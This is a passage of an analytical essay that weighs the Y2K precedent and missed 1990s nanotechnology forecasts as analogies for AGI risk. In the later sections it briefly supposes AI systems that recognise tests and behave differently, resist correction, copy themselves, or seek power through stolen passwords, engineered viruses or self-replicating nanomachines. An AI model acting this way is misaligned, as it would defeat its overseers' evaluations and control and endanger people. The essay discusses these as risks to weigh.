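His main evidence came from those who did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and a British business group advised travellers to avoid the country around the New Year. Much of eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. In the United States, surveys had found many small businesses unprepared. Yet all these countries and businesses had only minor trouble. Quiggin (2005), in *Mini Y2K on the way*, called the experience of such countries "clear evidence that the risks were overstated".

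Quiggin also thought people could have known this by mid-1999. Many programs deal with future dates, so the consultancy Gartner expected about 35 per cent of the failures during 1999 and only 10 per cent on 1 January 2000. No critical system was known to have failed in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate was that none would fail in 2000. This argument is less convincing than the one from Italy, because many of the organisations that depended most on computers had already repaired theirs by 1999, and those repairs could also explain the lack of known critical failures.

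Quiggin's argument about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, power stations and other equipment, was stronger. Much of the talk of social collapse had been about these chips. Quiggin reasoned that designers would not make a device depend on the right date, because changing a battery could reset the date. The Senate committee's figures support him. Forecasts from late 1998 and early 1999 predicted that 2 to 3 per cent of the chips would fail, but after tests in late 1999 the estimate fell to 0.001 per cent.

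People who credit the repairs reply that the unprepared were less exposed than they seemed. Suppliers had already corrected software and equipment sold worldwide. Early starters had also worked out which devices needed attention and developed tools that cut the cost of repairing each line of a large business program from an estimated $1 or $2 in 1996 to a few cents. Multinational companies fixed their foreign branches and pressed their host countries to prepare, and many countries did more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised. Others turned their clocks back or had staff ready to run equipment by hand. Many also depended less on computers than the United States did.

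Quiggin accepted that last point for very poor countries but called it "absurd" for Italy, where computers were widely used. He added that countries with older computers should have had more trouble, since old programs were the most likely to contain the defect. He also asked why Australia hadn't waited and borrowed other people's solutions, if that was possible. This is a fair criticism of Australia, but somebody had to pay for the first tools and tests.

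The Cooperation Center tried to answer the sceptics with an index of spending adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country. It ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden, a roughly 160-fold difference. The Center attributed part of this gap to the falling cost of repairs. But a fall from a dollar or two per line of code to a few cents explains perhaps a 20- to 70-fold difference, so Bulgaria probably did less repair work and also paid less for it.

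In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, Quiggin accepted that some systems had needed repair before the date. But he had sat on the board of a government organisation that mainly produced reports, and had thought it absurd to check whether its microwave ovens were ready. In the comments, a software engineer wrote that his team had found faults that would have affected laboratories serving millions of patients in Queensland, where a breakdown would have delayed urgent tests and left a backlog of perishable samples. Both accounts are believable. Hospitals, banks and benefit offices had good reason to repair their systems in advance, but much of the checking elsewhere was probably unnecessary.

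### What a quiet New Year proves

Suppose that, before the date, someone gives a probability p that unrepaired systems would fail badly. Let a be the chance of a quiet New Year if they would, and b the chance if they wouldn't. After a quiet New Year, the probability that unrepaired systems would have failed badly becomes

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

A country that made thorough repairs would probably have had a quiet New Year even if the defect was dangerous, so the probability of one in that case (a) might be 0.9. If the defect was harmless, the probability (b) might be 0.98, allowing for a little bad luck. If the probability that the defect was dangerous (p) was 50 per cent beforehand, a quiet New Year lowers it to about 48 per cent. That is almost no evidence for either the officials who claimed a success or the people who called the whole thing a hoax.

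A quiet New Year is more informative in a country that repaired little. The chance of one there might be only 0.2 if the defect was dangerous, against 0.95 if it was harmless. Observing one lowers the probability that the defect was dangerous to about 17 per cent. Quiggin was therefore right to look at Italy as well as the United States.

The replies to Quiggin imply that 0.2 is too low. If suppliers and borrowed tools had already removed most of the danger, an apparently unprepared country might have had a 0.6 chance of a quiet New Year even though the defect was dangerous. The result would be about 39 per cent. All these numbers are invented, but they show that the dispute depends largely on how unprepared Italy really was.

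Even a final figure of 17 per cent would not prove that the money was wasted, because nobody had this evidence when they had to decide. If repairs cost $100 billion and would prevent $1 trillion in damage, they are worth making whenever the chance of that damage is above 10 per cent. However, this calculation compares repairing everything with repairing nothing, whereas Quiggin proposed protecting the critical systems and repairing the others only after they failed. The additional spending needed to repair everything in advance would have prevented much less damage.

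Tests with the clock set forward are better evidence than what happened at the New Year, because they show directly what an unrepaired system would have done. Chrysler's plant would have had serious trouble, regardless of what happened in Italy. But no company could test all the world's systems together, so these tests could not show whether failures would have spread from one network to another.

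A successful repair can look like a response to a false alarm because it prevents the failures that would have shown it was needed. The public saw that Y2K repairs had cost an enormous amount and that the night had passed normally, but most of the faults engineers had found in testing were not known outside their companies. Rankin (2000), in *Rankin On Thursday*, a column published on 6 January, noted that some people were already calling the scare a conspiracy by computer consultants. Whether the repairs had worked or the alarm had been false, people who had made no preparations had also learned that waiting was safe.

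A false alarm can pass for a success in the same way. Quiggin pointed out that managers who paid for a full repair could say it had worked if nothing happened. Managers who chose to wait would get little credit for the savings, and could face blame or a lawsuit if anything broke. He suggested giving someone the official job of arguing against the consensus, as the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate" used to argue against proposed saints. He also wanted governments to evaluate such programmes properly afterwards. Australia had spent an estimated A$12 billion, but its 17-page official account did not try to compare costs and benefits.

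### Y2K in debates about AI and nanotechnology

In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to beat the nanotechnologists, because if nuclear war didn't come in Y2K, "grey goo will get us a few years later". He thought trying to slow nanotechnology would only put it in Saddam Hussein's hands instead of Zyvex's. Billy Brown, who quoted these remarks in his reply, had never found grey goo plausible. He expected even a fairly specialised assembler to have more parts than a space shuttle, so he thought progress would come in small steps and no group would get far ahead of the others.

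Later writers treated Y2K as a precedent. In a 2013 exchange on LessWrong, one participant was looking for past cases of people preparing for a speculative danger, to compare with preparing for AI. Another suggested Y2K, bans on human cloning, and the bunkers Albania built against invasion. The first asked how large the Y2K threat had really been. The second offered competing estimates of the cost and admitted leaning towards "fix it when it fails". They had run into the usual difficulty with this precedent, which is that people who disagree about whether the danger was real will draw opposite lessons from it.

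*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* raises no such doubts. Its author, who works on programming tools, learned from a mentor who had built repair software for Y2K. The author thinks humanity failed a test of coordination in the Covid-19 pandemic, and hopes the effort to prevent misaligned AGI will go more like Y2K. The post also gives reasons why Y2K was easier than the pandemic: specialists did most of the work, a repaired system stayed repaired, and people could change a system's date to see what would happen if they did nothing. One commenter thought this last advantage must have been decisive.

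Loeb instead thinks Y2K can help us notice the duller risks of AI, though it cannot show whether AI will end the world. Two-digit years became dangerous because people adopted them to save money and then built them into systems everyone depended on. Banks, telephone companies and the oil and gas industry are now adopting AI for similar reasons, so even people who refuse to use it may come to depend on it.

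Y2K is more like a flaw in a widely used AI model than like misalignment. If thousands of organisations used the same model, a flaw in it could affect them all at once, as the date defect could, even if the model had no unusual aims. The flaw would be harder to find, though, because programmers can search ordinary code for dates but cannot read a model's weights.

### Where the parallel fails

Y2K had a known date. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* reports that the Australian Treasury saw this as an advantage over most economic disturbances, because firms had time to plan. Neither AGI nor molecular nanotechnology has a known date, which makes it harder to judge whether preparations are late and easier to put them off. There may also be no date after which people can safely stop preparing.

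Engineers also knew how to fix a two-digit year. The same is partly true of runaway copying, since the Foresight Guidelines set out precautions long before anyone could build a free-living replicator. The guidelines do not cover a war fought with the products of nanofactories. For AGI, researchers have no agreed method for ensuring that a very capable system has the intended aims. Testing is also harder, because nobody has a nanofactory to test and an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently in it. The computers at Chrysler's plant acted on whatever date they were given.

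Y2K had no adversary. The defect could not adapt to a repair, and nobody was trying to restore it after a bank had corrected its programs. Computer security in 2026 is more typical of problems with an adversary. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that AI systems have been finding software flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. By 13 November the number of flaws disclosed that year had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. Recent breakdowns at Microsoft, Apple and other organisations suggested that hurried repairs were causing failures. Attackers can exploit any flaws that remain, and the work has no end date. An accident with replicators would be more like Y2K, unless the replicators evolved, but a war fought with nanotechnology would involve adversaries. With AGI, the adversaries could be people who misuse it and the system itself, if it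 resists correction.

Finally, hardly anyone gained by leaving the defect in. A company that repaired its payroll program benefited even if its competitors did nothing, so governments mostly had to inform and hurry organisations that already had a reason to act. Even so, the saving from postponing repairs was enough to delay the work for years. In a comment on Quiggin's essay, a programmer who started in the late 1980s recalled that developers knew about the problem then but did nothing about it, even when they overhauled old programs or wrote new ones.

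The incentives are stronger with AGI, because customers will pay for the same abilities that could make a system dangerous. With nanotechnology, they depend on the particular danger. A ban on replicators that can live outdoors would cost manufacturers little, so it might win the cooperation that Y2K did. But a government that gave up nanotechnological weapons would have to trust its rivals to do the same.

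## How far the comparison holds, and what missed nanotechnology forecasts show

People cite molecular nanotechnology as a missed forecast, unlike Y2K, which they cite as a danger that preparation may have averted. In the late 1990s, some well-informed people expected the technology to destroy humanity within about fifteen years, but nobody has yet built a nanofactory. Some of them now warn about AGI, so critics ask why anyone should believe them this time.

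### A war expected before 2015

Critics most often quote a forecast that Yudkowsky made in 1999. His words survive in a reply that den Otter sent to the Extropians list on 25 March that year. Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". He expected a "nanowar" before 2015 and thought it could come as early as 2003. The usual retelling gets the dates right, but it says he put the chance of human extinction from nanotechnology above 70 per cent. His figure covered every way humanity might fail, including an AI that killed everyone.

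Another of his remarks helps to divide up the 70 per cent. In a message that Billy Brown answered the next day, Yudkowsky called people's treatment by superintelligent machines "a fifty-fifty coinflip". He thought good treatment was about ten times as likely as all other happy outcomes together. If humanity's chance was 30 per cent, kind machines would account for about 27 points of that, and unkind machines for about 27 points of the 70. That leaves roughly 43 per cent for destruction before any superintelligence arrived, presumably most of it by nanotechnology. Yudkowsky did not do this sum himself, and his numbers were rough.

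He gave his reasons in an essay from that time, which Ben Garfinkel, an AI policy researcher, quotes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Laboratories could already make any DNA sequence and turn it into a protein, and microscope probes could put single atoms in place. Yudkowsky thought that 100 kilobytes of information from the future would be enough to specify a protein that could start nanotechnology overnight. He guessed that the technology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he considered deliberate misuse virtually certain.

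Yudkowsky was less settled on how nanotechnology would lead to catastrophe. In January 1999 he expected researchers to publish their methods naively, after which someone would reduce the Earth to grey goo or the threat would provoke a nuclear war. By August he was worried about purpose-built weapons instead. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) called nanotechnology the technology "most likely to wipe out the human race" and wanted a self-improving AI to be built before it, by 2010 or preferably 2005. He acknowledged that both technologies might develop more slowly.

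Some people disagreed at the time, including Brown, who thought humanity had a very good chance of surviving even without an early AI. By the end of 2015, no one had built a nanofactory or a free-living replicator, or fought a war with either.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Critics already disputed whether anyone could build a nanofactory. The best known was Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a football-shaped molecule of 60 carbon atoms. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he made two objections to assemblers. The first, which he called "fat fingers", was that to control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to hold both the atom it was placing and several neighbouring atoms involved in the reaction. Because its fingers would themselves be made of atoms, he argued, too few would fit in a space a nanometre across. The second, "sticky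 fingers", was that an atom would stick to the finger carrying it and not come off.

Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes build proteins without them. His machines would hold a reactive molecule by a larger handle and press it against the right spot, where it would react by ordinary chemistry. According to the encyclopedia article *K. Eric Drexler*, Drexler had difficulty getting Smalley to respond, but in December 2003 the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* published a four-part debate between them.

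Smalley now argued that a device that worked like a ribosome or an enzyme would need water, so it could not make the many materials that chemists cannot produce in water, such as crystalline silicon. Drexler pointed to research on enzymes that work in other liquids. He also did not want to use enzymes in the finished factory, where conveyors would carry molecules through a vacuum.

Ribosomes are good evidence that a machine of molecular size can assemble molecules to order. They are much weaker evidence for Drexler's factory, because a ribosome joins about twenty kinds of ready-made parts into soft chains, in water. Smalley's point about sticking also remains a practical question, because at this scale a machine usually has to bond to its load to hold it, and the bond then has to break in the right place.

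GiveWell interviewed Drexler, Chris Phoenix and three other scientists for its 2015 overview, and none of them suggested that the debate had settled anything. Two official reviews hadn't settled it either. The US National Academy of Sciences, at the request of Congress, gave the subject four pages. It identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but it did not think anyone could use them to reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient nanofactories would be, and it recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was dismissive and said it had seen no evidence for such machines in peer-reviewed journals. GiveWell notes that the few relevant pages of the Society's report seem to be about mobile assemblers, so its verdict may not apply to nanofactories.

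Drexler and Phoenix told GiveWell that a form of the technology powerful enough to be dangerous might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The field had received neither when the decade ended in 2025, so the forecast was not clearly wrong. Drexler blamed the slow progress on the lack of agreement, while the physicist Richard Jones thought the science was very hard.

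### From diamond to silicon

Experiments have so far supported Jones. In the early 2000s Freitas and Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration. They planned to be assembling structures with many tools in parallel by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030.

The first task was to put two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In the proposed tool, a small cage of atoms held the pair with two germanium atoms. In a computer simulation, the pair bonded readily to the diamond when the tool pressed it down, but in four trials out of five the tool pulled the pair away again as it withdrew, much as Smalley would have expected. In a later, more detailed simulation, the tool succeeded every time, but the simulations also showed that two tools would fuse if they touched.

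Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, criticised these plans in detail in 2004 and then agreed to try them. His team spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few blurred images of its surface. Whenever the probe lost the sharp arrangement of atoms at its tip, someone had to move it to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back. The team changed to silicon, where they could often repair the tip by pushing it gently into the surface. They flipped a tiny switch on silicon by force alone, but they never placed any carbon on diamond.

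A computational physicist who surveyed this work in 2023 guessed that nanofactories would take at least another 60 years at the current rate, if they ever came. Moriarty told him that nobody had built even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a probe. Another researcher, who had spent about nine months on the question, put the chance that some comparable technology was possible at 20 to 70 per cent. If it was possible, his middle estimate for its arrival was 2110. Both forecasters called their numbers guesses.

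The carbon patterns that CBN Nano Technologies reported in 2026 are a real advance on this. The company's tools usually released their carbon pairs, so the sticky fingers problem can be overcome, at least on silicon close to absolute zero. But the patterns were flat, and Drexler's assembler arm with its tape reader would need more than 50,000 times as many atoms as the largest pattern.

### What a failed warning counts against

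The sceptical argument about AGI starts from this history. A small group of people fascinated by future technology predicted, mostly from theory, that nanotechnology would soon kill everyone, and they were wrong. Many of the same people now use much the same reasoning to predict that AGI will kill everyone, so their warning deserves less trust than it would from people with no such failed forecast.

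The circles that discuss the two technologies do overlap. *Coming soon (or not)*, a post on Jones's blog Soft Machines, describes a planned film about Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of merging people with machines. Its planned interviewees included both Drexler and Yudkowsky. The Foresight Institute has also promoted discussion of both technologies for decades.

Garfinkel makes a careful version of the argument, about Yudkowsky alone. He cites other mistaken forecasts besides the one about nanotechnology. In 2001 Yudkowsky's institute expected its own AI to surpass people "probably around 2008 or 2010". In 2008 Yudkowsky still imagined a small team making the breakthrough in a basement with little computing power, but AI has since advanced by using enormous amounts of it. Garfinkel concludes that Yudkowsky's near-certainty about doom should carry no more weight than the opinion of any other clever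 person who has thought about AI for a long time. He admits he picked unflattering examples and agrees the risk deserves extremely serious attention.

Yudkowsky's defenders thought it unfair to bring up what he wrote at 19. On his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". One critic replied that disowning a forecast does not remove it from the record. That is true, but it also matters whether he learned from it. In 2021 he made fun of his 1999 dates in an imaginary dialogue and explained that hardly anyone he knew in 1999 gave probability ranges for their forecasts. This explains why his dates were too precise, but not why he misjudged how hard the engineering was.

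A discredited forecaster should not move anyone's opinion much in either direction. Suppose someone has other grounds for thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that AGI would be catastrophic. If a forecaster is three times as likely to warn of a danger when it is real as when it is not, his warning should increase that estimate to 25 per cent. If his record then shows that he is equally likely to warn either way, the estimate should return to 10 per cent, not fall to zero. People still have to judge the other grounds for themselves.

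The missed forecasts also don't show whether nanotechnology would be dangerous if it existed, because nobody has built it and its dangers remain untested. They neither strengthen nor weaken Gubrud's 1997 argument that fast factories would tempt rivals to strike first. They do count against confidence about dates and against treating a design on paper as nearly finished.

Some people object that the record is biased, because nobody would be alive to count a forecast of extinction that came true. That is a fair concern about extinction forecasts in general, but it matters little here because this forecast failed at an earlier step. There were no nanofactories in 2015, and if there had been, people could still have been alive to see them.

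Others fall back on the argument that even a small chance of extinction justifies a great deal of effort to prevent it. An online satire takes this reasoning to an extreme. If the future could hold 10⁵² lives, a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of saving it is worth a trillion lives today. At $3,000 a life, that would justify spending $3 quadrillion on friendly AI to stop the nanobots. The satire is a fair criticism of made-up probabilities, because no failed forecast could bring such a number down to zero, but it does not apply to someone who can give reasons for thinking the chance is 5 per cent.

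### Systems that people can test

The usual reply to the sceptics is that AI systems exist and people can measure what they do. By July 2026, AI models had solved 700 of the 898 hacking tasks in ExploitGym, the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody can produce a comparable number for nanofactories. In 1999 Yudkowsky had to start from a microscope that could move single atoms and extrapolate to a factory that could make anything, whereas forecasts about AGI start from systems that already write software and break into computers.

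The people giving the warning have also changed. When Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind modern AI, was asked about unfriendly machines at a conference in 2014, he said the field was far too primitive for such worries. He has since become one of the most prominent people to voice them. Bengio was never part of the nanotechnology circle, and he changed his mind as AI systems improved, so the record of 1999 is not evidence about his judgement.

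These measurements answer the doubt that the technology might never become capable of much. But a count of solved tasks measures what a system can do, not what it would pursue if nobody were watching, and a high score does not give a system money, machinery or authority. There is less evidence about how systems behave. Neither the attack on Hugging Face nor the UK AI Security Institute's count of unsanctioned actions shows a system that pursues its own aim for months or tries to gain power over people.

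Anyone who predicts extinction therefore still has to rely mostly on theory to argue that present agents will lead to a superintelligence with lasting unwanted aims. People went wrong about nanotechnology in the same way, because the theory passed over practical obstacles such as blunt probe tips. There may be similar obstacles to making AI much more capable, or to turning that ability into control of the physical world. There could equally be obstacles to making such systems safe, so the missed nanotechnology forecasts do not support only the optimists.

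### Nanotechnology inside the AGI scenarios

Some AGI scenarios depend on a form of nanotechnology that may be impossible. In 2022 Yudkowsky described what he considered the least that a hostile superintelligence could do. It would design "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and the elements in air. They would spread on the wind, hide in people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment. These machines resemble the grey dust that Freitas described in 2000, except that an intelligence directs them. Critics ridiculed the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", which Yudkowsky seems to have coined, and some took it as a reason to dismiss the risk from AGI altogether.

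His supporters reply that the slow progress of human scientists is a poor guide to what superintelligences could do. One of them guessed that a million cooperating superintelligences would have about an even chance of making some kind of powerful nanofactory within a few years, but only a 5 per cent chance of making it from diamond-like material. The physicist who surveyed the field thought that the need to run experiments would slow superintelligences down, however clever they were. Accurate simulations of molecules take days or weeks even on supercomputers, and somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and find out what went wrong. A fully automated laboratory could avoid some of these delays, but people would first have to build it. If the machines relied on human staff, somebody might also reveal what they were doing.

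The argument from aims does not depend on nanotechnology. An AI seeking power might gain it through money, persuasion, stolen passwords or an engineered virus. Nanotechnology would add speed and independence. Without it, a superintelligence would depend on people to run power stations and make computer chips until robots could replace them, so it would have a reason to keep people alive, and they would have longer to notice what was happening. Garfinkel recounts that in 2008 Yudkowsky thought it plausible that the world's output could grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week once an AI had nanotechnology. Any reason to doubt that nanofactories are possible is also a reason to doubt such forecasts. The failures at Nottingham are not evidence against a slower loss of control through computers and institutions that already exist.

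### What an analogy can support

Other writers have used nanotechnology as a model for handling AI rather than as a reason to ignore it. In a 2023 commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology*, Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley of Arizona State University argued that people developing AI could learn from how governments and scientists approached nanotechnology. Researchers began studying its possible harms early, and involved social scientists and the public as well as engineers. This is sensible advice about process, but most of that effort went into nanomaterials, whose dangers toxicologists can study in ordinary laboratories. It tells us little about how the same institutions would have coped with an arms race in nanofactories.

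The Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried a more systematic approach in 2013. To learn how well governments would handle AGI, it asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to study how they had handled similar events. He and Luke Muehlhauser listed six ways in which a case might resemble AGI. For example, its date might be hard to predict, the world might have little experience of it, or a good outcome might take years of preparation or the cooperation of many countries. They judged climate change a poor match, because they expected AGI to do far more damage, and the eradication of smallpox only somewhat similar. The 2008 financial crisis seemed close enough to give slight grounds for concern, since governments had managed it badly. Sinick and Muehlhauser looked at only a few cases and drew no firm conclusion.

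Their method is useful because it identifies which features a comparison depends on. The missed dates for nanotechnology are relevant to AGI because people forecast both technologies in similar ways. Drexler's argument that a factory doesn't need to be able to survive outdoors is relevant to AGI only to the extent that AI developers can also leave out the dangerous abilities and still have a product to sell. The table compares the features that matter most to the danger.

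| | Molecular nanotechnology | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | No nanofactory exists. Laboratories have placed or removed small numbers of atoms. | Capable AI agents exist. People disagree about whether any of them is an AGI. |
| Ability to copy itself | A nanofactory could make another if someone supplied power, materials and a design. A free-living replicator could do it alone. | Anyone with the files can copy a program quickly, and an agent might copy itself. Each copy needs a suitable computer. |
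| Aims of its own | None. | Possible, if training produces aims that nobody intended. |
| Cost of access | Nobody can get it now. It could be very cheap once the first nanofactory exists. | Very high for training a leading model, low for using one or retraining an open one. |
| Means of defence | Leaving out the abilities a replicator needs, treaties, and shields that nobody has built. | Secure networks, limits on access and better training. No agreed method for a superintelligence. |

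The two technologies are most alike in the row on copying, where both could multiply faster than people can build defences. They differ most in the row on aims. In the row on cost, they also differ in timing. Governments could still agree on rules for nanofactories before anyone owns one, but millions of people already use AI agents, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.
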